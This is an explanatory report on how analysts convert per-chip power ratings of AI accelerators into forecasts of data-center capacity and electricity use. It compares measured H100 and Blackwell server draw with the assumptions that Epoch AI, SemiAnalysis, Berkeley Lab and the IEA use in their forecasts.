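# Use of per-chip power figures in AI data-center electricity forecasts

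## How a chip's rated power becomes an estimate of grid demand

Data centers house servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that data centers used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Artificial intelligence (AI) accounts for much of their expected growth. AI work runs mainly on accelerators, which are chips built to do many simple calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the rest are custom designs such as Google's TPU. Utilities need to know how much electricity these chips will use because they must decide years ahead which power lines and generators to build.

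The companies that run the largest data centers rarely publish their electricity consumption, so outside forecasters tend to start from the published power rating of a single accelerator. They multiply it by the number of chips that manufacturers have shipped or expect to ship, then correct for what the rating leaves out, such as the rest of the server, the network, cooling, and the hours when the chips are not running at full load. The research organization Epoch AI, the market analysts at SemiAnalysis, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the United States and the International Energy Agency all use some version of this method. Forecasts differ because they use different chip counts and corrections.

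### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, measured in watts (W). A kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts, a megawatt (MW) is a million, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion. Energy is power multiplied by time. A server that draws 10 kW for an hour uses 10 kilowatt-hours, and a site that draws a steady 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh, trillions of watt-hours). Power lines and transformers must carry the most power a site may draw at any moment, so engineers plan them in megawatts or gigawatts, while annual consumption depends on the site's average draw.

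A capacity figure is the maximum power that equipment can draw or supply, and average draw is usually well below it. Critical IT power is the electrical capacity available to servers, storage and network equipment, excluding cooling and power losses. Interconnection capacity is the maximum power that a data center asks the grid operator to be able to supply, including cooling and a safety margin. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), Berkeley Lab's latest national study, estimates that sites use around half of their interconnection capacity on average, but adds that this figure is poorly documented. On that estimate, a site with a 100 MW connection draws 50 MW on average and uses 438 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, half of what it would use at a constant 100 MW. Grid planners face the same ambiguity. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*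 (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) quotes an employee of a Virginia utility asking "how much demand is that really?" about facilities that announce 100 MW of computing load.

Forecasts start with a chip's thermal design power (TDP), the heat, in watts, that its cooling must be able to remove. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so forecasters use TDP as the chip's maximum sustained power. A server's rated power is the maximum power stated by its maker, who usually adds up the TDPs of the components to calculate it. Idle power is what a server draws when switched on but doing no work, given as a share of rated power.

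Load factor is average power draw divided by capacity or peak draw. Some sources call this "utilization", which can be confused with compute utilization, a server's average computing level over a year as a share of its maximum. The two can differ widely because an idle server still draws power. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity used by its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.25, cooling, power conversion and lighting add 25% to the computing equipment's electricity use.

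### From one chip to a year of electricity

With these terms the general calculation is short:

average grid draw = chips installed × TDP × allowance × load factor × PUE

annual energy = average grid draw × 8,760 hours

The number of chips installed is past shipments minus retirements. The allowance is a multiplier that adds power for each chip's share of the surrounding processors, memory, fans, switches and storage. Multiplying chips, TDP and allowance gives the critical IT power, which is the capacity an operator has to build or rent. The load factor converts that capacity into average power, and PUE adds the power used by the building itself. Forecasters estimate these terms differently. Berkeley Lab, for instance, derives average server power from separate operating and idle levels.

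*AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), published by SemiAnalysis, calculates the power needed for a cluster of 20,480 H100s, the NVIDIA accelerator that then dominated AI data centers. Each chip has a thermal design power (TDP) of 700 W. NVIDIA sells the H100 in an eight-chip server, the DGX H100. The paper uses a figure of 10,200 W for this server, or 1,275 W per chip. The extra 575 W covers each chip's share of two Intel processors, two terabytes of memory, network cards and internal switches. Storage, management servers and the switches between servers bring the total to 1,389 W per chip.

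| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 20,480 × 700 W | 14.3 MW |
| With the rest of the server | 20,480 × 1,275 W | 26.1 MW |
| With storage and networking (critical IT power) | 20,480 × 1,389 W | 28.4 MW |
| Average computing load | × 80% load factor | 22.8 MW |
| Average draw from the grid | × PUE of 1.25 | 28.4 MW |
| Energy over a year | × 8,760 hours | 249,185 MWh |

The cluster's average draw from the grid equals its critical IT power only because the average load, 0.80 of critical IT power, is multiplied by a PUE of 1.25. Patel and colleagues give a PUE of 1.5 to 1.6 as typical for enterprise colocation, where companies rent space in a shared building, and say that some purpose-built sites claim less than 1.10. The same cluster would average 34 MW at a PUE of 1.5 and 25 MW at 1.10. The match between average draw and critical IT power also makes it easy to overlook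 peak demand, which would be about 35.6 MW with all the computing equipment at its full 28.4 MW and a PUE of 1.25.

The chips' combined TDP is 14.3 MW, and the final draw is about twice that. Nearly all of the increase comes from the allowance for other hardware inside the server, because the other adjustments roughly cancel out. A forecast that only multiplied H100 shipments by 700 W would therefore miss about half the load.

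Patel and colleagues describe the 10,200 W as the server's "expected average power" in normal operation. If that were right, multiplying it by 80% would adjust twice for the server running below its maximum power. Researchers who have metered such servers treat 10,200 W as the manufacturer's rated maximum, and their measurements support this.

### What H100 servers draw

Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured the power draw of one eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory while it trained AI models. They took whole-server readings from the rack's power distribution units. They trained an image classifier, ResNet, twice, once processing 512 images at a time and once 4,096. They also trained a language model, Llama2-13b, to answer questions about pictures. For an upper bound, they ran a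 stress test that loaded the GPUs, CPUs and memory together.

| Workload | Average GPU utilization | Median draw | Share of 10.2 kW rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | none | 1.86 kW | 18% |
| ResNet, batches of 512 | 36% | 4.68 kW | 46% |
| ResNet, batches of 4,096 | 77% | 6.26 kW | 61% |
| Llama2-13b | 93% | 7.92 kW | 78% |
| Stress test, GPUs and processors | 100% | 8.43 kW | 83% |

The server's highest reading, during the stress test, was 8.48 kW, more than 1.7 kW below its rating. Compute utilization cannot stand in for load factor, because the server drew 46% of its rated power at 36% utilization, as the table shows. Power draw also depends heavily on how the programmer sets up the job. The two ResNet runs had the same model and task, but the small-batch run drew about a quarter less power, took 26 hours instead of five, and used four times the energy (123 kWh against 30).

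One server with one cooling arrangement is limited evidence about commercial training, which uses thousands of servers at once. Newkirk and colleagues, an overlapping team, combined the Brookhaven readings with data that a cloud provider, Sustainable Metal Cloud, had submitted to the industry benchmark MLPerf. The combined data covered nine training workloads run on one to 64 servers, each with eight H100s and a 10.2 kW rating. Average draw per server ranged from 4.6 kW to 7.79 kW, so the most power-intensive workload averaged 76% of the rating. The highest momentary reading was 8.76 kW, or 86%.

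They then compared ways of estimating the energy of a training run from its length. Multiplying the hours by the chips' combined TDP, 5.6 kW per server, gave an average error of 27%. Using the server's rated power gave 37%. A fitted curve did much better, with an error of about 11% on the workloads behind it and 5% on four others:

average draw = idle power + β × log(x) / (α + log(x))

Here x is the number of arithmetic operations per server in each training step, idle power is 1.86 kW, and α is 5.11. The coefficient β is 6.89 kW for language models and 6.28 kW for image networks. As x grows, power draw rises toward a ceiling, quickly at first and then very slowly.

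TDP underestimates a server's power draw because it covers only the accelerators. In eight of the nine workloads, the whole server averaged more than 5.6 kW. The exception was the small-batch ResNet run, in which the GPUs spent much of their time waiting for data. TDP is close to the chip's own peak draw. When Vercellino and colleagues at the National Laboratory of the Rockies stress-tested H100s, they recorded a mean peak of 696 W, against a specification of 700 W, and 72.5 W at idle.

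Rated power overestimates demand for a different reason, which is that it assumes every component peaks at the same moment, and components seldom do. During training, chips also pause computing to exchange results, and the power of the whole cluster dips. Vercellino and colleagues measured the total power of 16 four-GPU servers swinging between roughly 12 kW and 48 kW while training an image generator. Estimates of annual energy don't need to allow for the worst case, but designers of wiring have good reason to plan for the rating, since too little supply does far more harm than too much. Brookhaven's racks, for example, supply 70 kW to five servers rated at 51 kW in total. Latif and colleagues concluded that a sixth server would fit without reducing the planned margin. Six servers at the highest measured draw would use 50.9 kW, about the same as the rating for five.

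Newkirk and colleagues considered a hypothetical site with 20,000 H100s training for 90 days. The site would use 49 GWh at the 7.3 kW per server that their curve predicts, and 68 GWh at the rated 10.2 kW. In the SemiAnalysis example, the 2,560 servers average 8.16 kW each after the 80% load factor, which is higher than any of the nine measured averages. If the measured curve held for these servers, they would average 7.3 kW and their load would be about a tenth lower. An 80% load factor therefore looks somewhat high even for a cluster that trains continuously all year.

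These measurements have limits for forecasting. They cover only training, while the power draw of servers that answer users' queries rises and falls with demand. The benchmark data may also understate the draw of fan-cooled servers. According to Firmus' *Global leadership*, a company account of what appear to be the same runs, the servers sat in immersion-cooled racks, where liquid replaces fans. Some runs were also very short. A Llama job averaged 7.73 kW per server on eight servers but only 5.91 kW on 64, where it finished in about two minutes and start-up probably took much of that time. Estimates of idle power also differ. Brookhaven's 18% came from a laboratory machine, and industry experts told Smith and colleagues that commercial operators may keep servers in a readier state that draws up to 50% of rated power, though a hardware architect at a chipmaker stood by 20%.

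### Blackwell-generation servers

NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, raised the TDP to 1,000 W for the B200 and 1,100 W for the B300. Fewer public power measurements exist for whole Blackwell servers than for H100 servers. ServeTheHome's *ASRock Rack 8U8X-GNR2 SYN B200 Review NVIDIA HGX B200 8-GPU Server* reports just over 2.9 kW at idle and just over 12.5 kW at maximum load. That maximum is about 87% of the roughly 14.3 kW at which NVIDIA rates its own eight-GPU B200 server, close to the 83% to 86% that H100 servers reached at their peaks. The comparison is only a rough guide because the ASRock and NVIDIA servers differ. The review gives no average over a training run, which an energy forecast would need.

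Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) found in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* that the chips alone drew 36% to 97% of TDP, depending on the model they ran. A large vision transformer pushed both the B200 and the B300 above 90%. On one image network, the B300 drew about a third of its TDP and ran at less than a fifth of the B200's speed. Zand and colleagues suspect that immature software was the cause, though they could not rule out delays in the processor that feeds the chip. Either way, a low power reading on a new chip may be a poor guide to what the same chip will draw a year later.

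NVIDIA now also sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, and *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) gives the design power of the GB200 version as 120 kW. That is 1,667 W per chip, or about 1.4 times its 1,200 W TDP, compared with 1.8 times for the H100 server. A forecaster who applied the H100 multiplier to the new racks would overestimate their power by almost a third. The multiplier also depends on how the buyer configures the rack. Meta's own GB200 rack has twice as many CPUs per accelerator and double the network bandwidth, and at full component power it needs 72.1 kW for 36 chips, or about 2,000 W each.

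Meta planned for less than that maximum. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes how the company fitted 83,000 of these chips into a 150 MW site. Simulations suggested that capping each chip at 1,000 W would reduce its performance by only 5%, and that the power saved would make room for enough extra chips for the whole site to do 9% more work. Meta set the cap at 960 W. It also counted several other components below their maximum power and took about another 10% off the total because the components would not all peak together, which gave a budget of 49.2 kW per rack. After measuring the running cluster, Meta's engineers raised the cap to 1,020 W, still 15% below TDP. The site's 150 MW nonetheless works out at about 1,800 W per chip, because it also has to power the processors, the network and the supporting servers.

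## Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis: forecasting gigawatts of AI capacity

Meta's 1,800 W per chip is close to the figure Epoch AI had used two years earlier in a forecast, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). At the time, the computation used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold each year. Epoch AI examined whether power, chip production, data or communication delays would end that trend before 2030, and expected power to be the first limit. It separately calculated how much power the largest training run of 2030 would need and how much a single American company could obtain.

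### Power for one training run

The first calculation starts from a peak demand of 1,700 W per H100. Epoch AI multiplied the chip's 700 W TDP by 1.96, to cover the other hardware in an NVIDIA reference cluster, and then by a PUE of 1.2. SemiAnalysis's figure of 1,389 W is based on the same NVIDIA design but leaves out cooling. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest language models of the time, on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 W each, those chips needed 27 MW.

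If training computation kept growing at the same pace, the largest run of 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, 5,000 times as many as Llama. On the same hardware and in the same number of days, that would need 136 GW, more than a quarter of average US generation. Epoch AI divided this figure by 24 because it expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to less precise 8-bit numbers to double that, and training runs to last three times as long.

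| Assumptions | Power of the largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|
| All three changes | 5.7 GW |
| No switch to 8-bit numbers | 11 GW |
| No longer runs | 17 GW |
| No gain in chip efficiency | 23 GW |
| None of the three | 136 GW |

Epoch AI rounded the first result to 6 GW. A 20% error in the watts per chip would shift it by only about 1 GW, whereas leaving out any one of the three changes would at least double it. The assumption about longer runs differs from the other two because it reduces power but not energy use. Making a run three times as long cuts the power it needs to a third, which helps a developer who is short of grid capacity but doesn't lower the electricity bill.

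### Power that one company could obtain

The second calculation doesn't use chip ratings. US data centers drew a little over 20 GW on average in 2024. Dominion, the largest utility in northern Virginia, had reported that its data centers used 60% of their capacity on average, and experts told Epoch AI that 40% to 50% was typical. Dividing 20 GW by those shares gives a total capacity of 33 to 50 GW, and Epoch AI settled on 40 GW. Growth of 15% a year, in line with forecasts from utilities and banks, would raise that to about 90 GW in 2030. Non-AI data centers would need 60 GW of that total if they grew by 8% a year, which leaves 30 GW for AI.

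Several companies would share the 30 GW. Epoch AI estimated that the best-supplied one, probably Google, owned about a third of the world's AI chips and could devote 80% of its chips to a single run. That is 26% of the total, or 8 GW spread over several sites. Since this is more than the 6 GW required, Epoch AI concluded that the trend could continue.

The 30 GW left for AI is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers, so it depends heavily on the assumed growth in total capacity. If total capacity grew by 10% a year instead of 15%, only 11 GW would remain for AI and the largest run could draw about 3 GW. At 20% a year, 59 GW would remain and the run could draw 15 GW. Epoch AI's range of 2 to 45 GW reflects this uncertainty but is too wide to rule out much.

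### A higher forecast in 2025

A year later Epoch AI prepared a new forecast for EPRI, a non-profit that carries out research for the electricity industry. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) gives 4 to 16 GW for the largest training run in 2030. Instead of scaling up one model, it combines three annual growth rates:

growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

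Computation grows by a factor of 3.6 to 4.9 a year, efficiency by 33% to 52%, and run length by 10% to 20%. Drawing values at random from these ranges many times gives a median growth in power of 2.6-fold a year, with 80% of cases between 2.2 and 2.9. The starting point is also new. It comes from a trend line through the power use of the largest models, which reaches about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. Five years of growth from there gives the 4 to 16 GW, with about 9.5 GW at the median rate.

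The 2024 inputs imply growth of 2.4-fold a year, which would turn the same 80 MW into 6.8 GW. Efficiency explains little of the difference, since the old assumption falls near the middle of the new range. The main change is in run length, which Epoch AI had assumed would grow 20% a year, a rate now at the top of the range. Many runs already took about 100 days, and earlier research had found that none should exceed 14 or 15 months, because a competitor who started later with better chips and methods would finish at the same time with a better model. If runs cannot get much longer, developers need more chips working at once.

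That last step is uncertain, as EPRI acknowledges. A developer who cannot lengthen a run may buy a bigger cluster or settle for less computation, and the upper end of the forecast assumes the bigger cluster. The lower end only extends the 2.2-fold annual growth in power since 2018. In a separate dataset of AI supercomputers, power grew 1.95-fold a year, which would take 80 MW to only 2.3 GW by 2030. The lower half of the range is therefore much easier to defend than 16 GW. The forecast also does not test whether anyone could supply the power, which was the purpose of the second calculation in 2024.

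*Scaling Intelligence* also estimates the capacity of all AI data centers, and here the watts per chip matter again. In mid-2024 the world had AI chips equivalent to about 4 million H100s. At roughly 1,500 W each, they needed 6 GW, and growth since then suggested about 9 GW for 2025. EPRI rounded this to 10 GW, which also agreed with an estimate from the research organization RAND, and assumed that half was in the United States. Four projections then led to these capacities in 2030:

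| Basis of projection | Growth per year | World | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of installed NVIDIA chips, less efficiency gains | 64% | 120 GW | 60 GW |
| Fastest plausible growth in chip production | 70% | 140 GW | 70 GW |
| Big cloud companies' investment, at its 2025 growth rate | 40% | 100 GW | 50 GW |
| The same investment, at Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast rate | 5% | 60 GW | 30 GW |

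The two investment projections also rely on a per-chip figure. About half of the $371 billion that the cloud companies planned to spend in 2025 would go on chips. That would buy around 5 million B200s, which would need 10 GW at close to 2,000 W each. EPRI's headline figure of more than 50 GW for the United States thus requires investment to keep growing at roughly its 2025 pace. It also depends on the assumed American share. One dataset of large clusters put 75% of their computing power in the United States. Using that share would make every figure in the last column 50% higher.

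### Epoch AI's counts in 2026

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied the number of each type of chip by its TDP, added up the results and multiplied by 2.5 to cover servers, networks, cooling and power losses. The result is capacity rather than consumption, but Business Today (2026), reporting on a Stanford study with nearly the same figure, wrote that AI data centers "were using" 29.6 GW.

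Even as a measure of capacity, 30 GW is probably somewhat high. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the estimate, describes a whole facility's draw as roughly twice the TDP of its chips, which would give 24 GW. The 30 GW estimate uses a multiplier of 2.5, which implies 2,500 W for a Blackwell chip with a TDP of 1,000 W. Meta's site has 1,800 W per chip, or about 2,200 W if that excludes cooling and the PUE is 1.2. The database also counts chips from delivery, although owners may need more time to bring them online, and it does not subtract retired chips.

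Yet 24 GW is still well above what the earlier forecasts suggested. If half of it is in the United States, as EPRI assumes, the US share is 12 GW, compared with the 5 GW EPRI had allowed for 2025 and the 30 GW the 2024 analysis had expected only in 2030. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an Epoch AI overview, that US AI data centers could reach 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues. In two years, Epoch AI's US figure for 2030 has risen from 30 GW to more than 50 GW and then to 100 GW. The 2024 analysis used forecasts from utilities and banks to limit total data-center capacity, and assigned to AI what remained after other data centers had grown. The later figures extend the growth of AI itself, with no such limit.

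Epoch AI also counts individual sites, using satellite images, permits and company statements. Where it knows the chips, it multiplies their number by the power of each chip's server, and elsewhere it infers the power from the visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists these sites as the largest in November:

| Site | Critical IT power |
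|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW |

About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the top three could easily be in a different order. Their size fits the 2024 forecast that campuses of 1 to 5 GW would likely be possible by 2030.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is growth of 2.3-fold a year, close to the lower end of EPRI's range for training runs. Known plans imply slower growth. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, which would mean a doubling in about 17 months. But these plans include only sites where construction has begun, and developers can build quickly. Ostrovsky notes that xAI opened a 140 MW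 data center in 122 days. A training run can also use several sites, so slower growth in site capacity would not necessarily limit the growth of the largest runs.

### SemiAnalysis: chips against buildings

SemiAnalysis combines a count of chips with a count of buildings and sells the result to investors, equipment makers and cloud companies. To estimate demand, it forecasts shipments of each type of accelerator and multiplies them by the power each chip needs, including its share of the other equipment. Patel and colleagues give the example of NVIDIA, which stock-market analysts expected to ship at least 3 million GPUs in 2024. At 1,389 W each, those GPUs would need about 4.2 GW of critical IT power.

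The supply side is a register of data centers, which in 2024 covered more than 3,500 in North America and used regional totals from the research firm Structure Research for the rest of the world. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* now tracks over 5,000 facilities through property records, permits, public-records requests and satellite images. The first signs of a new data center are land purchases and permits, followed by foundations, then the generators and cooling equipment that show how much power the building can handle. Comparing supply with demand shows which companies have ordered more chips than they can power, which a shipment forecast alone cannot do because it assumes that every chip will be plugged in.

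In March 2024 Patel and colleagues forecast that worldwide demand for critical IT power would rise from 49 GW in 2023 to 96 GW in 2026, including about 40 GW for AI. They dismissed as alarmist an old scenario, based on growth in internet traffic, in which data centers would use 24% of the world's electricity by 2030. But they thought the International Energy Agency's (IEA) forecast for AI was far too low. *Electricity 2024*, an IEA report, suggested that AI data centers would use 90 TWh in 2026, which Patel and colleagues converted to about 10 GW of critical IT power, or 7.3 million H100s. They expected demand for AI capacity to pass 10 GW by early 2025. By the end of 2024, they expected NVIDIA alone to have shipped chips that together draw as much power as more than 5 million H100s.

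The conversion from 90 TWh to 10 GW holds only under SemiAnalysis's assumptions of an 80% load factor and a PUE of 1.25. An annual use of 90 TWh is an average draw of 10.3 GW, and under those assumptions average draw equals critical IT power. At a 60% load factor with the same PUE, the same energy would correspond to nearly 14 GW of equipment.

Later data nonetheless support the forecast. In Epoch AI's quarterly sales table, the NVIDIA chips shipped from 2022 to 2024 have a combined TDP of about 3.6 GW, equal to that of 5.1 million H100s. Chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei bring the total above 5 GW. With supporting equipment, an H100 needs roughly twice its TDP. If the same were true of all these chips, they would require just over 10 GW of critical IT power at the start of 2025, as Patel and colleagues had predicted.

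Later estimates also support the criticism of the IEA. EPRI cites estimates that data centers used 415 TWh in 2024 and that AI accounted for 15% of it, or 62 TWh. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, consumption by AI-focused data centers grew by 50% in 2025. That implies AI used about 93 TWh in 2025, more than the IEA's figure for 2026.

SemiAnalysis's forecast of 40 GW for AI in 2026 can be checked only roughly. Epoch AI's 30 GW for the end of 2025 corresponds to 12 GW of chip TDP, about 7 GW of it added during that year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year. Allowing for chips that become 40% more efficient each year, 2026 would add about 12 GW of TDP, for a total of about 24 GW. The forecast of 40 GW of critical IT power is about 1.7 times that total, which is between the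 ratios of 1.4 for a Blackwell rack and 2.0 for an H100 cluster. SemiAnalysis's forecast for AI therefore looks about right, at least for chips delivered. Its 96 GW for all data centers is harder to check, because only paying clients can see the site counts.

### Uptime Institute's 2.5 GW

Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and studies how they operate, made a much lower estimate from the same NVIDIA shipments. In *Gen AI power consumption surges higher faster*, Bizo (2025) estimated that generative AI was drawing 2.5 GW of IT power worldwide at the end of March 2025, a quarter of the 10 GW that SemiAnalysis had forecast. Bizo argued that some models had exaggerated the average power of AI hardware, because average utilization was probably nearer 70% than 100%, even for training, and servers seldom stayed close to their rated power even when busy.

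The H100 measurements support Bizo on the second point, since even the training job that used the most power averaged only 76% of the server's rating. But SemiAnalysis forecasts 10 GW of capacity, while Bizo estimates 2.5 GW of consumption. Most of the gap comes from such differences in what the two figures cover. Neither figure includes cooling, so PUE doesn't contribute to the gap.

| Step | IT power |
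|---|---|
| Capacity for all makers' AI chips (SemiAnalysis) | 10 GW |
| NVIDIA's share, about 70% | 7 GW |
| Average draw, at a load factor of 59% | 4.1 GW |
| Draw of generative AI (Uptime Institute) | 2.5 GW |

The 59% figure assumes servers run at 76% of their rated power 70% of the time and otherwise idle at 18%, the level measured at Brookhaven. Counting only NVIDIA removes 3 GW, and using consumption instead of capacity removes another 2.9 GW. If commercial servers draw more power when idle, consumption would be closer to capacity and more of the gap would remain unexplained.

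The remaining 1.6 GW is partly due to Uptime Institute counting only generative AI, since many NVIDIA chips are used to recommend videos, rank advertisements or run scientific simulations. Other chips still lacked a building or a power connection. Leaving out the chips sold before 2023 and those shipped in the last quarter of 2024 would reduce the 4.1 GW to about 2.9 GW. Bizo does not publish the shipment numbers or the exact method, so a lower chip count could equally explain the rest.

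Some evidence suggests that 2.5 GW was too low even for what it was meant to measure. Bizo expected generative AI to reach 5 GW of IT power by the end of 2025 and estimated the corresponding annual consumption at 38 TWh, including cooling. A steady 5 GW at the stated PUE of 1.3 would use 57 TWh, so the 38 TWh may describe a year in which the load was still rising. The IEA's growth rate implies about 93 TWh for AI-focused data centers in 2025. Both figures measure consumption and include cooling, so neither PUE nor the difference between capacity and consumption can explain why the IEA-based figure is more than twice Bizo's. AI work other than generative AI accounts for some of the gap, but it would have to use more electricity than generative AI to account for all of it.

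## Berkeley Lab and the International Energy Agency: from shipments to annual electricity use

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis mainly forecast capacity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the IEA forecast annual electricity use, so they also have to estimate how heavily servers are used over a year. Berkeley Lab developed its method over two decades of studying US data centers, and the IEA applies a version of it globally.

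### Berkeley Lab's model

Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, described the model in its present form, and Smith and colleagues updated it in June 2026. The calculation has five steps:

1. Berkeley Lab takes shipment counts and forecasts from the market research firms IDC and Omdia. In the 2026 update, US shipments of accelerators rise from just over 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030.
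2. Each year's shipments join the installed base, and those from five years earlier leave it. Five years is the assumed average life of a server with accelerators.
3. The researchers sort the accelerators into types of server, with two, four or eight GPUs or with custom chips, and average the makers' rated power for each type. A rack of 72 GPUs counts as 18 four-GPU servers.
4. They convert rated power into average power over the year.
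5. They multiply average power by the number of servers and by 8,760 hours, add storage and network equipment, and multiply the total by PUE.

The fourth step uses two equations:

operational power = rated power × operational fraction

average power = operational power × compute utilization + idle power × (1 − compute utilization)

A server's operational fraction is the share of its rated power that it draws while working. Shehabi and colleagues set it at 70%, because H100 servers had averaged 74% in training runs and commercial work would be less uniform. For an eight-GPU H100 server rated at 10.2 kW, operational power is therefore 7.14 kW. Idle power, at 20% of the rating, is 2.04 kW. The server's electricity use then depends on whether it trains models or does inference, which means running a finished model to answer users.

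| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Compute utilization | 80% | 20% |
| Contribution of operational power | 5.71 kW | 1.43 kW |
| Contribution of idle power | 0.41 kW | 1.63 kW |
| Average power | 6.12 kW | 3.06 kW |
| Share of rated power | 60% | 30% |
| Energy over a year | 53.6 MWh | 26.8 MWh |

The same machine uses half as much electricity for inference as for training, and more than half of the electricity it uses for inference is consumed while it is idle. Smith and colleagues expect training to account for only about 20% of AI server power by 2030. Weighting the training and inference results accordingly gives an average of 36% of rated power, less than half the 80% load factor that SemiAnalysis applied to its H100 cluster.

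The equation treats a server as either working normally or idle. This suits training better than inference, where a server may be partly loaded for hours. At Brookhaven, an H100 server with its GPUs 36% busy drew 46% of its rated power, while the equation gives 38%. If inference servers behave the same way, the model underestimates their electricity use.

### From 176 TWh to 649 TWh

Shehabi and colleagues estimated that US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, and forecast 325 to 580 TWh for 2028. They reached the ends of that range by setting every uncertain input to its lowest or highest value at once, and gave no central forecast.

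The update has one, called the Reference Case. It puts consumption at 192 TWh in 2024 and 649 TWh in 2030, which would be 11.8% of US electricity. Its figure for 2028 is 464 TWh, near the middle of the earlier range. The estimates for past years fell slightly, because IDC had lowered its count of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024 and because Smith and colleagues now assume that inference servers do less work. They also changed one group of inputs at a time to see how much each matters:

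| Case | Electricity use in 2030 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Reference Case | 649 TWh | |
| 15% fewer accelerators | 578 TWh | −10.8% |
| 15% more custom chips | 664 TWh | +2.4% |
| Four-year life for accelerators | 590 TWh | −9.1% |
| Inference utilization and idle power both 30% instead of 20% | 782 TWh | +20.6% |
| All low values together | 521 TWh | −19.6% |
| All high values together | 843 TWh | +29.9% |

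Shortening the assumed server life from five years to four removes one of the five years of shipments from the installed base. Electricity use falls by much less than a fifth, because the year removed is 2026, when shipments are smaller than in later years. The four-year case also assumes that owners buy no extra servers to replace those that retire early. Smith and colleagues argue that current orders already reflect how long buyers expect the hardware to last. But if servers fail sooner than expected, some owners will replace them, and the reduction in electricity use will be smaller.

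The last single change matters most, even though it adds no hardware. It would raise the example server's average power on inference from 3.06 kW to 4.28 kW, so the server would use more energy with the same wiring, cooling and grid connection.

Smith and colleagues estimate capacity by dividing 649 TWh by 8,760 hours, which gives an average draw of 74 GW. They assume that sites use 50% of their interconnection capacity, which brings the total to 148 GW. In the higher-inference case, the same installed equipment would use 782 TWh, so capacity would stay at 148 GW and sites would use about 60% of it. Assuming 50% use in that case too would wrongly add 30 GW of grid connections.

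The 50% comes from outside the model and is a little hard to reconcile with the other figures. AI servers account for 55% of the 649 TWh, or 357 TWh, an average of 41 GW. If that is 36% of their rated power, their ratings total about 113 GW before counting cooling or other equipment. To fit everything into 148 GW, operators would probably have to plan for less than the full rating, as Meta did.

### What counts as one chip

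Between the two Berkeley Lab studies, forecasts of the number of GPUs and custom chips shipped in 2030 fell by as much as half, but forecasts of revenue from these chips rose substantially during 2025. Manufacturers were moving toward fewer, larger and more expensive chips, so the drop in shipments did not mean a similar drop in power.

A large GPU contains several dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. IDC's analysts told Smith and colleagues that the supply of dies currently limits the market, which makes the total amount of silicon easier to predict than the number of finished GPUs. IDC therefore converts future high-end GPUs into equivalents of NVIDIA's B300, based on the number and size of their dies. Berkeley Lab gives each equivalent the power of a B300, so its rated power for a four-GPU server rises only slightly after 2026, to account for extra memory.

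Suppose a GPU sold in 2030 has twice the silicon of a B300 and twice its 1,100 W TDP. A million of these GPUs count as two million B300-equivalents, and their combined TDP is 2.2 GW by either count. Multiplying the million GPUs by 1,100 W would give half the correct total, and multiplying the two million equivalents by 2,200 W would give double. Counting in B300-equivalents at 1,100 W each avoids both errors, even if NVIDIA changes the number of dies per GPU.

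It does not allow for a change in power per unit of silicon. The B300 has the same two-die layout as the B200 but a 10% higher TDP, and better cooling could let later designs draw even more power. More efficient manufacturing could reduce it. Growth in memory may also exceed the small allowance for it in Berkeley Lab's ratings. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) projects that the memory in leading GPU systems will grow from under 150 gigabytes in 2023 to more than 1,000 by 2027. The IEA also reports a shortage of this memory that could last until at least late 2027. During the shortage, memory may limit shipments more than the supply of dies does.

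The underlying shipment counts are uncertain too. Analysts derive them partly by forecasting revenue and dividing it by an assumed average price. Manufacturers' order books extend only six months to two years ahead, so they don't cover most of the hardware that will be running in 2030.

### Idle power, inference and custom chips

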